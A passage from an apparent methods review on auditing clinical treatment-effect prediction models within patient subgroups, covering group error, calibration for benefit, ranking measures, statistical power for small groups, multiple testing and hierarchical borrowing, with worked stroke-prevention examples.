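Age and sex also seem to change treatment effects less often than one might expect. *Age-treatment subgroup analyses in Cochrane intervention reviews* (Liu, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2019) checked 928 systematic reviews of trials and found 65 analyses that compared effects between distinct age groups. Seven reported a statistically significant difference, when about three would be expected by chance alone. The paper cites an earlier study in which 7% of 109 comparisons between men and women were significant, again only a little more than chance would produce.

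These results make pooling a reasonable starting point, but they are weaker than they look. Half of the age analyses included 810 patients or fewer, too few to detect most differences. Of the 189 reviews that planned to compare age groups, 162 reported no such analysis, most often because they lacked the data. The trials that Hanlon and colleagues used weren't designed to find such differences either, and few participants had more than three additional conditions. According to *Representation of people with comorbidity and multimorbidity in clinical trials*, trial participants have about half as many additional conditions as patients in the community.

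A drug can also reduce risk by the same proportion in two groups and still benefit them by different amounts. If it cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter, it prevents 5 strokes per 100 patients whose risk is 20%, and 10 per 100 whose risk is 40%. Hanlon and colleagues measured effects on outcomes such as fractures in relative terms, so their findings are compatible with large differences in absolute benefit. A model that predicts absolute benefit would need to account for each patient's starting risk before it could safely pool the groups.

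The best evidence for pooling also comes from groups that are large enough to study. *Disparities in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer (NSCLC) by Age, Sex, and Race* reviewed 21 trials of immune therapies for lung cancer and found no clear difference in survival benefit between White and Asian patients. In the trials that reported race, about a third of participants were Asian and 1.5% were Black. No trial reported a separate analysis for Black patients because there were too few, so these trials couldn't test the assumption behind pooling their data with other patients' data.

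## How can predicted effects be checked when no patient's true effect is observed?

In a randomised trial, researchers can estimate the average effect in a group of patients and compare it with the average of the model's predictions for them. A subgroup audit is a planned comparison of this kind, done before doctors use the model. It can show, for example, that a model overestimates the benefit for women over 75, but because it compares only averages, it cannot show which of those women's predictions are too high.

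### Accurate outcome predictions are not enough

Developers can easily check how well a model predicts outcomes, but a good result is weak evidence that its predicted treatment effects are accurate. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, show this with a simulated trial of 1,000 patients, in which two of four recorded characteristics changed the treatment's effect. They fitted two regression models. One used only the two characteristics that changed the effect. The other used all four but assumed that one of these two had no influence on the effect.

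The model with all four characteristics predicted outcomes better than the simpler model, with a typical error of 1.03 rather than 1.08. But its typical error in the predicted effect was 0.42, compared with 0.12 for the simpler model, and the average true effect was only 0.29. Predictions for 10,000 new simulated patients gave similar results, so overfitting wasn't the cause.

Most of the differences between patients' outcomes have nothing to do with the treatment. A characteristic that raises the outcome by the same amount on either drug helps predict outcomes, but it cancels out when the analyst subtracts one predicted outcome from the other to get the predicted effect. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their stroke trials. Even simple models predicted outcomes precisely, but their predicted effects failed in new patients.

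Researchers who develop new learners usually score them in simulations, by the mean squared error of the predicted effects:

(1/n) Σ (τ̂(xᵢ) − τ(xᵢ))²

Here τ̂(xᵢ) is the predicted effect for patient i and τ(xᵢ) is the true CATE. The researchers can calculate this score only because they invented τ(x). A good score shows that a method works on patients who resemble the invented ones, but real patients may differ from them.

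### Decisions to make before seeing the results

An audit starts with a finished model. If the developers adjust it after seeing the results, they need new data to test the adjusted version. The auditors need nothing from the model except its prediction for each patient in the audit, so a hospital can audit a commercial model even if it can't find out how the model works or which data went into it.

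Next, before looking at the outcomes, the auditors name the groups they will check and the largest error they would tolerate in each. If they chose the groups afterward, they would tend to pick those where the predictions looked bad by chance.

The tolerable error should depend on the treatment decision. Tajik, Zafarmand and colleagues (2018), in *Development and evaluating multimarker models for guiding treatment decisions*, recommend starting with the treatment threshold, the smallest benefit worth treating for. Their example is the cervical pessary, a device meant to prevent premature birth in twin and triplet pregnancies. The pessary costs €38 and has mild side effects, so they set the threshold at zero.

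A blood thinner can cause serious bleeding, so a hospital might want to give it only to groups in which it prevents at least 3 strokes per 100 patients. If the model predicts that the drug will prevent 6 strokes per 100 patients in a group, an overestimate of more than 3 would mean treating people who shouldn't get the drug, so 3 per 100 is a natural limit for the error.

The auditors also have to decide what counts as passing. Xu and Yadlowsky (2022), in *Calibration Error for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, argue that auditors should start by assuming that the error is at least as large as the limit, and approve the model only if the data make that unlikely. If auditors instead passed any model whose error did not differ significantly from zero, a small audit would usually pass even a bad model. Xu and Yadlowsky propose their test for a model's error over all patients, but the same logic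 applies to a single group.

The audit data should come from a randomised trial if possible, because health records can mislead even a careful auditor. In an earlier example, unequal access to drug A made it look 3 points better than it was in a poorly insured group. A model fitted to those records would predict the extra 3 points, and an audit on records from the same clinics would show them too, so the model would pass.

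The check must also use patients who were not in the model's training data. One model that Chen and colleagues tested ranked patients by benefit almost perfectly in its training data, scoring 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored 0.49 in new patients from the same trial. Finally, the trial must have enrolled the group being checked. Many heart-drug trials did not enroll patients with chronic kidney disease, so they can't be used to check a model's predictions for that group.

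### Comparing predicted and observed effects

For each group, the auditors calculate:

group error = mean predicted effect − (mean outcome if treated − mean outcome if untreated)

The trial's two arms supply the two mean outcomes. The standard error is approximately the one from the previous section, except that each arm has its own standard deviation:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

For a yes-or-no outcome that happens to a share p of patients, s² is p(1 − p).

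Suppose a model predicts that a blood thinner will prevent 6 strokes per 100 women over 75. A trial whose data weren't used to train the model includes 800 such women in each arm. Strokes occur in 160 of the untreated women (20%) and 152 of the treated women (19%). If the outcome is avoiding a stroke, its mean is 81% with the drug and 80% without it.

- Group error: 6 − (81 − 80) = 5 percentage points
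- Standard error: √(0.81 × 0.19/800 + 0.80 × 0.20/800) = 0.0198, or about 2 points
- z = 5/1.98, or about 2.5

If the model were right about this group on average, an error this large in either direction would occur in only about 1% of trials. The model almost certainly overestimates the benefit, but the size of the error is less clear, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.9 points. Because that interval includes the hospital's limit of 3 points, the audit doesn't quite show that the error exceeds the limit. The model still clearly fails under Xu and Yadlowsky's rule. With a standard error of 2 points, even a model with an observed error of zero could not have convincingly passed.

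### From errors to wrong decisions

A 5-point error matters only if it changes who gets treated. *Predictive approaches to heterogeneous treatment effects*, a review of methods, describes a way to calculate the consequences that Vickers and colleagues proposed:

net benefit = fall in the event rate − (share of patients treated × treatment threshold)

The second term converts the harms of treatment into the same units as the strokes. If the model recommends the drug for all the women over 75, the net benefit is 1% − (100% × 3%) = −2%. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so following the model would be worse by the equivalent of 2 strokes per 100 women, or 32 among the 1,600. If the threshold were 0.5 percentage points, the drug would still be worth giving despite the same error, because its 1-point benefit would exceed the threshold.

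The observed benefit is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to +5 strokes prevented per 100, which includes the threshold of 3. The auditors have good reason to distrust the prediction of 6, but the trial doesn't show that these women should go without the drug.

In practice, predictions vary within a group, so the model recommends treatment for some members and not others. Tajik and colleagues therefore estimate the observed effect separately in patients for whom the model recommends treatment and in those for whom it doesn't. If the drug's effect is below the threshold in the first set, or above it in the second, the model is recommending the wrong treatment.

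### A more precise estimate of the observed effect

The raw difference between the arms is noisy, partly because some patients were always more likely to have a stroke than others. Auditors can remove some of this noise with doubly robust scores, the same stand-ins that doubly robust learners use. In a trial with two equal arms, the formula from the first section simplifies to:

- Treated: m₁(x) − m₀(x) + 2(Y − m₁(x))
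- Untreated: m₁(x) − m₀(x) − 2(Y − m₀(x))

Here m₁(x) and m₀(x) are the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The auditors average the scores over the group and use the result instead of the raw difference.

The outcome model can be wrong without biasing the average score. Suppose it predicts that 85% of the women over 75 will avoid a stroke with the drug and 80% without it, while the true figures are 81% and 80%. The treated women's scores then average 5 + 2(81 − 85) = −3 points, and the untreated women's average 5 − 2(80 − 80) = 5 points. The average over both arms is 1 point, the true effect. This works because the auditors know the exact probability of treatment, which the trial's designers set.

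A better outcome model makes the estimate more precise. If it explained 30% of the variation in outcomes, the standard error in the example would fall from 2.0 to about 1.7, as if the trial had enrolled 40% more patients. For an event like a stroke, baseline characteristics usually explain less than that.

Xu and Yadlowsky recommend splitting the trial into parts and scoring each part with outcome models fitted to the others, so that no patient's outcome influences their own predictions. Their method also works on health records, but auditors then have to estimate each patient's probability of treatment. This makes the scores only approximately right, and a hidden confounder would still bias them.

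### A formal test for group bias

Persson and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test. They define a model's group bias as the average gap between its predicted effects and the true CATEs in group g. For effects measured as differences, that is:

b_g = E[τ̂(X) − τ(X) | G = g]

The average gap between predicted and true effects in a group, b_g, equals the group's mean predicted effect minus its average true effect, which can be estimated from a trial. The group error in the stroke example is an estimate of b_g calculated this way.

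The test divides the estimated bias by its standard error and, at the 5% significance level, detects bias if the ratio is beyond ±1.96. Persson and colleagues suggest estimating the standard error with a bootstrap, in which the analyst repeatedly draws a random sample of patients from the group, with replacement, and recalculates the bias each time to see how much it varies. Auditors who test several groups need a stricter cut-off. A second version of the test compares a group's bias with the average bias in everyone else, which helps distinguish a model that is wrong about one group from one that is equally wrong about all of them.

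They tried the method on an experiment at the travel site Booking.com, with countries as the groups and 18.5 million visits in each arm. The predicted effects varied much less between countries than the observed ones, as expected if regularisation had pulled them toward the average. The estimated bias ranged from about −2 to over +4 standard deviations of the observed country effects among the countries with the fewest visits, but stayed within 1 for the five largest countries. Some of the wider range among countries with few visits must be noise, although the company had already dropped countries with fewer than 10,000 visits.

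### When correct predictions fail the test

Persson and colleagues warn that averaging CATEs doesn't in general give the group average effect, even if the model is correctly specified. For effects measured as differences, the warning needs narrowing. The group average effect is always

τ_g = E[ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X, G = g] | G = g ].

The inner average is the average effect among group members with characteristics X. If it equals τ(X), averaging the correct CATEs over the group gives exactly the group's average effect. The inner average can differ from τ(X) only if group membership changes the effect in a way that the recorded characteristics don't capture.

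The enzyme variant from the previous section is an example of this, because the data included neither genotype nor ancestry. An audit that obtained patients' ancestry from another source would find a group error of 5.6 points for those with African ancestry, even though the model had made the best possible use of its inputs. The auditors would be right to fail the model for this group, but a better learner couldn't reduce the error using the same inputs.

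If the model's inputs include the group label, a correct model can't have this problem, so any group error must come from estimation, as in the small simulation by Persson and colleagues.

Correct predictions can also fail a check if the auditors measure effects as ratios. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of stroke from 40% to 20% in half of a group and leaves it at 10% in the other half. The risk ratios are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. But in the whole group, the risk falls from 25% to 15%, a ratio of 0.6, so a perfect model would appear wrong.

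Persson and colleagues solve this by weighting each patient's ratio by her untreated risk divided by the group's average untreated risk. The weights here are 1.6 and 0.4, so the weighted average is (1.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1)/2 = 0.6. They also mistakenly state that the unweighted average can never be too low. If the drug instead halved the 10% risk and left the 40% risk unchanged, the unweighted average would still be 0.75, but the group's ratio would be 0.9.

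A group's odds ratio may not equal any weighted average of the odds ratios in its subgroups. If a drug cuts the risk from 80% to 50% in one half of a group and from 50% to 20% in the other, the odds ratio is 0.25 in both halves. In the whole group the risk falls from 65% to 35%, which is an odds ratio of 0.29. Auditors can avoid this problem by comparing risk differences, which they need anyway to apply a treatment threshold.

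### Calibration for benefit

A group error of zero doesn't mean that the predictions are right for the group's members, because individual errors can cancel out. Other measures can detect some of these errors, but most miss others. The table shows how five measures, each calculated within a single group, respond to two kinds of error.

| Measure | Every prediction is 5 points too high | Errors cancel out in the group average |
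|---|---|---|
| Group error | Detects | Misses |
| Calibration for benefit | Detects | Usually detects |
| C-for-benefit | Misses | Can detect if the ranking changes |
| Targeting curve | Misses | Can detect if the ranking changes |
| Net benefit of the treatment rule | Detects if treatment decisions change | Detects if treatment decisions change |

Calibration for benefit is how closely predicted effects match the average effects among patients with similar predictions. The auditors sort patients by predicted effect, divide them into, say, five or ten equal bins, and compare each bin's mean prediction with its observed effect. If the model is well calibrated, plotting one against the other gives a diagonal line with a slope of 1. Tajik and colleagues note that calibration matters most near the treatment threshold, where a small error can change the decision.

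In Zhao's simulated minority, the pooled model got the average effect exactly right, but the calibration slope shows that its predictions vary too much from patient to patient. The true effects within the minority have a variance of 1.25. The predictions have a variance of 1.25 + 0.81 = 2.06 because they also vary with an irrelevant blood test, so the slope is 1.25/2.06, or about 0.6. Patients whose predicted benefit is 2 points above the group's average would gain only about 1.2 points more than average.

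Good calibration across all patients can hide poor calibration in a smaller group. Suppose women over 75 make up 10% of a bin in which the model predicts a benefit of 6 points for everyone. If they gain 1 point and the others gain 6.5, the bin's average benefit is 5.95 points, close to the predicted 6. Auditors therefore need to check calibration within the group, which leaves few patients in each bin.

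*Personalizing Maintenance Rituximab in Follicular Lymphoma* sorted test patients into quarters by their predicted benefit from continuing rituximab. The observed benefit rose steadily from the lowest quarter to the highest, but this is weak support for the model because each quarter had only 20 patients and treatment wasn't randomised. Even with ten patients on each treatment and a 20% risk of progression, the standard error of each observed effect would be about 18 percentage points.

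Noise in the bins also inflates summary scores. If auditors square the gap between predicted and observed effects in each bin and average the results, a perfectly calibrated model with a standard error of 2 points per bin scores about 4 instead of 0. Xu and Yadlowsky correct for this by multiplying two separate estimates of the gap for each patient, one from her own doubly robust score and one from the other patients in her bin. The chance errors in the two estimates are nearly independent, so they tend to cancel out.

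Chen and colleagues scored the model against a simpler method that predicts the overall average effect for everyone. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average calibration gap to the simpler method's. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means that doctors would get more accurate predictions by using the overall average for every patient.

### Measures that depend on ranking

A hospital with a limited supply of a treatment may mainly want to know who would gain most from it. The c-for-benefit is a popular measure of how well a model ranks patients by their benefit from treatment. The analyst pairs each treated patient with a similar untreated one and takes the difference in their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is 1 if only the treated patient did well, −1 if only the untreated patient did, and 0 if they fared the same. The analyst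 then compares pairs whose observed benefits differ. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the greater observed benefit also has the greater predicted benefit. Random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

Even a perfect model can score less than that. Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022), in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination*, give an invented example of surgery for two grades of tumour.

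| Tumour grade | Surgery helps | No difference | Surgery harms | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74% | 1% | 25% | 0.49 |
| High | 68% | 18% | 14% | 0.54 |

The perfect model ranks high-grade patients first because their average benefit is larger. But a random high-grade patient benefits more than a random low-grade patient in only 22.2% of comparisons, and less in 23.8%. The perfect model's c-for-benefit is 0.491, so an analyst who relied on this score would choose random ranking, which scores 0.5, over the perfect model.

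The c-for-benefit also depends on how the analyst pairs patients. Xia and colleagues compared pairing by characteristics with pairing by predicted benefit in many simulated populations. The two scores were usually within 0.05 of each other but differed by as much as 0.25. For this reason, Efthimiou and colleagues consider it unclear what quantity the c-for-benefit estimates. *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect* (Maas, Kent and colleagues, 2023) bases its measures of calibration and overall accuracy on matched pairs too, so the choice of pairs probably also affects them. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) proposes a version of the c-for-benefit that replaces the pairs with an outcome model's predictions, but it is reliable only if that model is correct.

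The targeting curve avoids pairing altogether. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define it as:

TOC(u) = average effect among the share u of patients with the highest predictions − average effect among all patients

The four patients in the first section's invented table had effects of +9, +5, +2 and −4, averaging +3. If a model ranked them in that order, TOC would be 9 − 3 = 6 for the top quarter and 7 − 3 = 4 for the top half. A useless ranking would give a flat curve at zero. Researchers summarise the curve by the area under it, which gives most weight to the patients at the top, or by the Qini coefficient, which weights both ends of the ranking equally. They can estimate both measures from doubly robust scores.

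None of these measures depends on the size of the predicted effects. Adding 5 points to every prediction for women over 75 would not change their ranking, so the group's c-for-benefit and targeting curve would also stay the same. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, assessed its model with the Qini coefficient, a rank-weighted average effect and the c-for-benefit. A model could score well on all three and still greatly overestimate how much steroids help.

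### The value of following the model

Auditors can also estimate how patients would fare if doctors followed the model's recommendations. In a trial with two equal arms, about half the patients happen to get the treatment the model recommends, and their outcomes show how well its recommendations work.

Tajik and colleagues did this for the pessary, which had shown no significant benefit in the trial as a whole. Their model recommended it for 35% of the 808 women, and they estimated that following the model would cut the rate of bad outcomes around birth from 13.5% to 8.1%. But they built and evaluated the model on the same trial, and one of its interaction terms, for women with a previous premature birth, was very imprecise (odds ratio 14, confidence interval 1.5 to 131). Some of the apparent gain may well be chance, and they call for validation in another trial.

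A related measure, the population average prescriptive effect (PAPE), compares the model's choices with treating the same share of patients at random. It measures the gain from picking the right patients, but it can miss the worst errors in a small group. In the stroke example, the model recommends the drug for every woman over 75. Randomly selecting 100% of them would also treat every woman, so the group's PAPE is zero whether the drug prevents 6 strokes per 100 or only 1. Net benefit is more useful here because it compares the model with treating nobody.

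Any measure of value also has to be calculated separately for the group. If women over 75 make up 1% of all patients, 2 extra strokes per 100 of these women lower the net benefit for the whole population by only 0.02 per 100.

*Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination* (Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures in 20 invented populations, using the true CATEs as the predictions. One measure, the concentration of benefit, reached its maximum of 1 in eight of the populations. In one of these, using the true CATEs to choose treatment raised the share of good outcomes by only half a percentage point compared with random treatment. The measure equals 1 whenever the average effect is zero, so it can be at its maximum even when patients hardly differ in how they respond.

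### Who would truly benefit?

A more intuitive check would be to take the patients in each group who would truly benefit and calculate the share the model selects for treatment. *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proves that even a perfect randomised trial generally doesn't provide enough information to determine this share.

In the stroke example, the drug reduced the rate of strokes from 20% to 19%. The trial could have produced this result if the drug prevented strokes in 1% of the women and caused none, or if it prevented strokes in 20% and caused them in another 19%.

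Suppose the model recommends the drug for half of these women. In that half, the drug cuts the stroke rate from 20% to 18%, and in the other half the rate stays at 20%. If the drug never causes a stroke, everyone it helps is in the first half, and the model identifies all of them. But if the drug prevents and causes equal numbers of strokes in the second half, up to 20% of the women there could benefit, compared with as few as 2% in the first half. At those limits, the model would identify only 2 of every 22 women who benefit, or 9%.

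Kallus and Zhou show that auditors can calculate the share exactly if they assume the treatment harms no one. They can't test this assumption, and it is doubtful for many drugs. A blood thinner, for example, prevents strokes caused by clots but can cause strokes by bleeding. A weaker assumption gives a range instead. If the drug causes a stroke in at most 1% of the women in either half, the model finds between 67% and 100% of those who benefit. If two groups' ranges overlap, as they easily could, the auditors can't tell which group the model serves better.

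### When a gap between groups is not the model's fault

Models often score worse in one group than in another, but a lower score alone doesn't show that a model is faulty. The c-for-benefit in Bouvier and colleagues' populations ranged from 0.54 to 0.98, even though every prediction was perfect. The scores were highest where some patients gained a lot and others lost a lot. If a drug's effect varies widely among younger patients but hardly at all among women over 75, even a perfect model will score lower for the older women.

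Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) make the same argument about outcome prediction in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They show that even the best possible model generally performs unequally across groups whose characteristics or outcomes differ, however large and representative the dataset. Measures such as the share of true cases the model identifies will differ between groups, but the model can still be perfectly calibrated in each. This is a good reason to base an audit on the group error and calibration, because a perfect model has a true group error of zero in every group, as long as the recorded characteristics capture any difference in effect between groups.

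Pfohl and colleagues also suggest investigating a gap by reweighting the whole population to resemble the group in some characteristic, such as kidney function, and then comparing the model's performance in the reweighted population and the group. If the gap disappears, the difference in kidney function accounts for it.

However, this method can hide failures caused by underrepresentation, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose most women over 75 have poor kidney function, and the model is inaccurate for everyone with poor kidney function because the training data included few such people. Reweighting would remove the gap in measured error between the older women and everyone else, but the older women would still get bad predictions. Auditors who trace a gap to kidney function should therefore calculate the group error for everyone with poor kidney function before dismissing the gap.

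## How much can a check show about a small group?

A subgroup audit has the least statistical power in the groups that most need auditing. Suppose a trial of a blood thinner enrolled 10,000 patients and gave the drug to half of them. Patients with severe kidney disease make up 5% of the trial, so the auditors have data on 500 of them, 250 in each arm. Across the trial, 20% of untreated patients and 15% of treated patients had a stroke. The model predicts this 5-percentage-point reduction in stroke risk for everyone, including those with severe kidney disease.

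If the prediction is right for them, the standard error of their observed effect is

SE = √(0.20 × 0.80/250 + 0.15 × 0.85/250) = 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is about ±6.6 points, compared with ±1.5 points for the other 9,500 patients. Even an observed benefit of exactly 5 points would be compatible with anything from slight harm to more than double the predicted benefit.

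Now suppose the drug does nothing for this group, so 20% have a stroke in both arms. The group error (mean predicted effect minus observed effect) is then 5 points on average, with a standard error of 3.6. The auditors would detect the error at the 5% significance level only if it came out above 1.96 × 3.6 = 7 points, which happens in about 29% of trials. To detect it 80% of the time, they would need about 2,000 patients with kidney disease, and a trial with the same mix of patients would have to enrol 40,000.

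Outcome predictions are easier to check than treatment effects. To check the model's prediction of the group's 20% stroke risk, auditors could use all 500 patients in one estimate, with a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing two arms of 250 doubles the standard error, so an audit of treatment effects needs four times as many patients for the same precision.

### A non-significant error is not a pass

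Suppose the audit finds a group error of 4 points, with a 95% interval from about −3 to +11 points and a p-value of 0.26. The auditors could truthfully report no significant difference between predicted and observed benefit, and a hospital might take this as approval even though the interval includes errors as large as 11 points.

One safeguard is to report the minimum detectable error, usually defined as the error that the audit would detect 80% of the time:

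minimum detectable error = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

For the patients with kidney disease, the minimum detectable error is 2.8 × 3.6, or 10 points. Since the model predicts a benefit of 5 points, an overestimate that large would mean the drug causes as many strokes as it was supposed to prevent. For the other 9,500 patients, it is 2.3 points.

*Methodological criteria for the assessment of moderators in systematic reviews*, a consensus study, applies the same reasoning to differences in effect between groups. A null result counts as evidence only if the test had high power to detect the smallest difference that matters. Analysts must choose that difference in advance and never use the observed one. Power calculated from a non-significant observed difference is always below about 50%, so it adds nothing to the p-value.

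Equivalence testing goes further by requiring evidence that the model's error is small, as Xu and Yadlowsky proposed for whole populations. If the auditors tolerate an error of up to 3 points, the model passes only when the 90% confidence interval for its error in the group lies entirely between −3 and +3. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for overestimates and one for underestimates. With 500 patients, the 90% interval is about ±5.6 points, so no model could pass, even with an observed error of zero.

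The table lists what a check could show for larger groups. Its last column gives the tightest error limit a model could meet if its observed error were zero.

| Patients from the group | Trial size if they make up 5% | Chance of detecting a 5-point error | Minimum detectable error | Tightest limit a model could pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4,000 | 14% | 16 points | 8.8 points |
| 500 | 10,000 | 29% | 10 points | 5.6 points |
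| 2,000 | 40,000 | 80% | 5 points | 2.8 points |
| 5,500 | 110,000 | Over 99% | 3 points | 1.7 points |

The check would need about 5,500 patients from the group to give a perfect model an 80% chance of passing at the 3-point limit. If the auditors only want to rule out overestimates, about 4,000 would be enough.

For most small groups, a check can't establish whether a model passes or fails. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which is about fairness in prediction models generally, recommends calling these groups unresolved and reporting their size, confidence interval and minimum detectable error. If auditors suspect harm in a group too small to test, it suggests using other evidence, such as which characteristics the model uses and how people apply its results. For a drug, useful evidence might include whether the kidneys clear it from the body.

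Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, show how easily auditors can misread a result with no statistically significant gap. They audited models that predict the risk of 16 diseases, not treatment effects, and used only simulated patients. The gap in error rates between age groups averaged 11 percentage points, but it wasn't significant for any disease. The smallest age group had only about 30 patients with the disease, so the minimum detectable gap was 33 points.

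The gap was larger for race (27 points) than for food insecurity (19 points), but it was statistically significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases for race, compared with all 16 for food insecurity. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, compared with 123 for food insecurity. Only patients with the disease count toward a model's miss rate, so a group's total size can be misleading.

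According to Roy and colleagues' formula, 12 of the 15 characteristics they tested had too few patients to detect a gap of the size observed. The formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that both groups in a comparison are as small as the smaller one. Seven of those 12 characteristics were significant for every disease.

Trial reports can also give false reassurance. They often call a drug's effect consistent across groups because a test of interaction, which compares the effect in one group with the effect in everyone else, wasn't significant. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that trials rarely have the power for such tests. If a trial is just large enough to detect its overall effect, the effects in two equal halves of its patients must differ by about twice that overall effect for the test to detect the difference. For a group that makes up a share p of the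 patients, the multiple is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 4.6 when the group is 5% of the patients.

### Checking many groups at once

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when the model is right. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The group error in the patients with kidney disease would then have to exceed 10.8 points instead of 7 to be flagged, and the chance of detecting a true error of 5 points would fall from 29% to 5%. Roy and colleagues used the milder Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups flagged.

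Equivalence tests don't need this correction if the hospital will approve the model only when every group passes, because a single failure blocks it. But under that rule, good models would almost never be approved. A perfect model with an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 independent groups has only a 1% chance of passing in all of them, so it makes more sense to approve a model separately for each group.

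The false-alarm problem is worse if auditors search the data for groups with large errors, because they make far more comparisons than they report. Rigdon, Baiocchi and Basu (2018), in *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials*, simulated a heart-disease trial of 6,000 patients in which none of the recorded characteristics changed the treatment's effect. Logistic regression still produced 448 groups with supposedly different effects, and a causal forest produced 24. They simulated only one trial of each kind, so the exact numbers mean little.

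Rigdon and colleagues attribute false groups to chance differences between the two arms within a group. For instance, the treated members might have healthier kidneys. The standard error accounts for these differences only if the auditors named the group in advance. The researchers' method, which first matches treated and untreated patients, found no false groups. However, in a simulated trial of 200 patients, it also missed two groups whose effects did differ.

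Even when auditors name groups in advance, the number of groups grows quickly as they combine characteristics. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and two levels of kidney function make 80 combinations, with an average of 125 patients each in the trial of 10,000. The minimum detectable error for a group of 125 is 20 points, as large as the risk of stroke without treatment.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated this limit for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people. If a model turns down 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them turned down, before auditors can call the difference significant. A group of 35 people chosen at random would all be turned down about 2.5% of the time. In *KAISEN*, some combinations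 of race and insurance had about three patients with the disease, and the minimum detectable gap was 102 percentage points, which is impossible because a gap cannot exceed 100 points.

The usual formulas also become unreliable in such small groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) tested a standard approximation of the power to detect a difference in accuracy between two outcome models. The approximation agreed reasonably well with simulations only when there were about 200 patients or more. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian test when any count in the comparison is below 30, which makes the interval more trustworthy but still leaves it wide.

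Merging small groups increases statistical power, but it can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose the model predicts a 5-point benefit for each of two groups of 500 patients, and the true benefit is zero in one and 10 points in the other. The average benefit in the merged group is 5 points, which matches the prediction even though the model is off by 5 points in each group.

*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) describes an earlier audit of a risk model that a US health system had used to help decide which COVID-19 patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. The researchers had too few patients to assess smaller racial groups separately, so they put everyone who was neither white nor Black, including Asian and American Indian patients, in one group. They concluded that the result for this group had little use.

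### Borrowing strength from other groups

A hierarchical model shrinks each group's result toward the overall one, so each estimate draws on the other groups' data. It assumes that the groups' true effects come from a common distribution. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance, describes the result as a weighted average of the group's own estimate and the overall one. In the simplest version, the weight on the group's own data is

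w = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across groups.

Suppose the trial observes no benefit in the patients with kidney disease and a benefit of 5 points overall. If τ is 2 points, then w = 4/(4 + 13), or about 0.24, and the hierarchical estimate of the group's benefit is 3.8 points. The group error shrinks from 5 points to 1.2. The 95% interval for the benefit narrows to between 0.4 and 7.2 points. If the drug does nothing for these patients, that interval wrongly excludes zero. If τ is 5 points, the estimate is 1.7 points. The estimate depends heavily on τ, and a trial with only a few groups provides little information about τ.

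Borrowing information from other groups brings back an assumption that the audit was meant to test. The hierarchical model is valid only if the groups are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the auditors have no reason to expect one group's effect to differ from the rest in a particular direction. That is hard to defend for patients whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. If regularisation had already pulled the treatment-effect model's prediction for these patients toward the average, a hierarchical audit would pull its own estimate of their effect the same way, and the two would agree partly because they share an assumption.

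Lewis, Viele and colleagues (2025) quantify the trade-off in *Ethical clinical trial design and differences in treatment effects*. They consider a trial with 250 patients each in Africa, the Americas and Europe, and ask whether the drug speeds recovery in Africa. A hazard ratio of 1.4 means treated patients recover at a 40% higher rate, and 1.0 means no effect.

| True ratio in Africa | True ratios in the other two regions | Chance of finding an effect in Africa, separate analysis | With borrowing |
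|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 70% | 90% |
| 1.4 | 1.3 and 1.1 | 70% | 79% |
| 1.4 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 70% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 1.0 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 2.5% | 11% |

Borrowing helps even when the effects differ moderately. Lewis and colleagues consider the large differences in the third and fifth rows unusual, which is a fair reason to borrow when planning a trial. An audit, however, is meant to catch the situation in the last row, where a drug works for most patients but not for one group. In that row, borrowing more than quadruples the chance of wrongly finding a benefit.

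*From mechanism to phenotype*, an article on trials that test one drug in several diseases, cautions that Bayesian models don't solve the small-sample problem. When data are sparse, these models rely more on their prior assumptions. Auditors can still use a hierarchical model to rank groups for further study, a task shrinkage did well in simulations by Wolbers and colleagues. To certify a model for a small group, they should report the results with and without borrowing information from other groups, and be wary of a pass that depends on borrowing.

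Some methods borrow more selectively. Wastvedt and colleagues wanted to estimate how often the COVID-19 model missed patients who would have become seriously ill without treatment. They rewrite a group's miss rate as

overall miss rate × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases).

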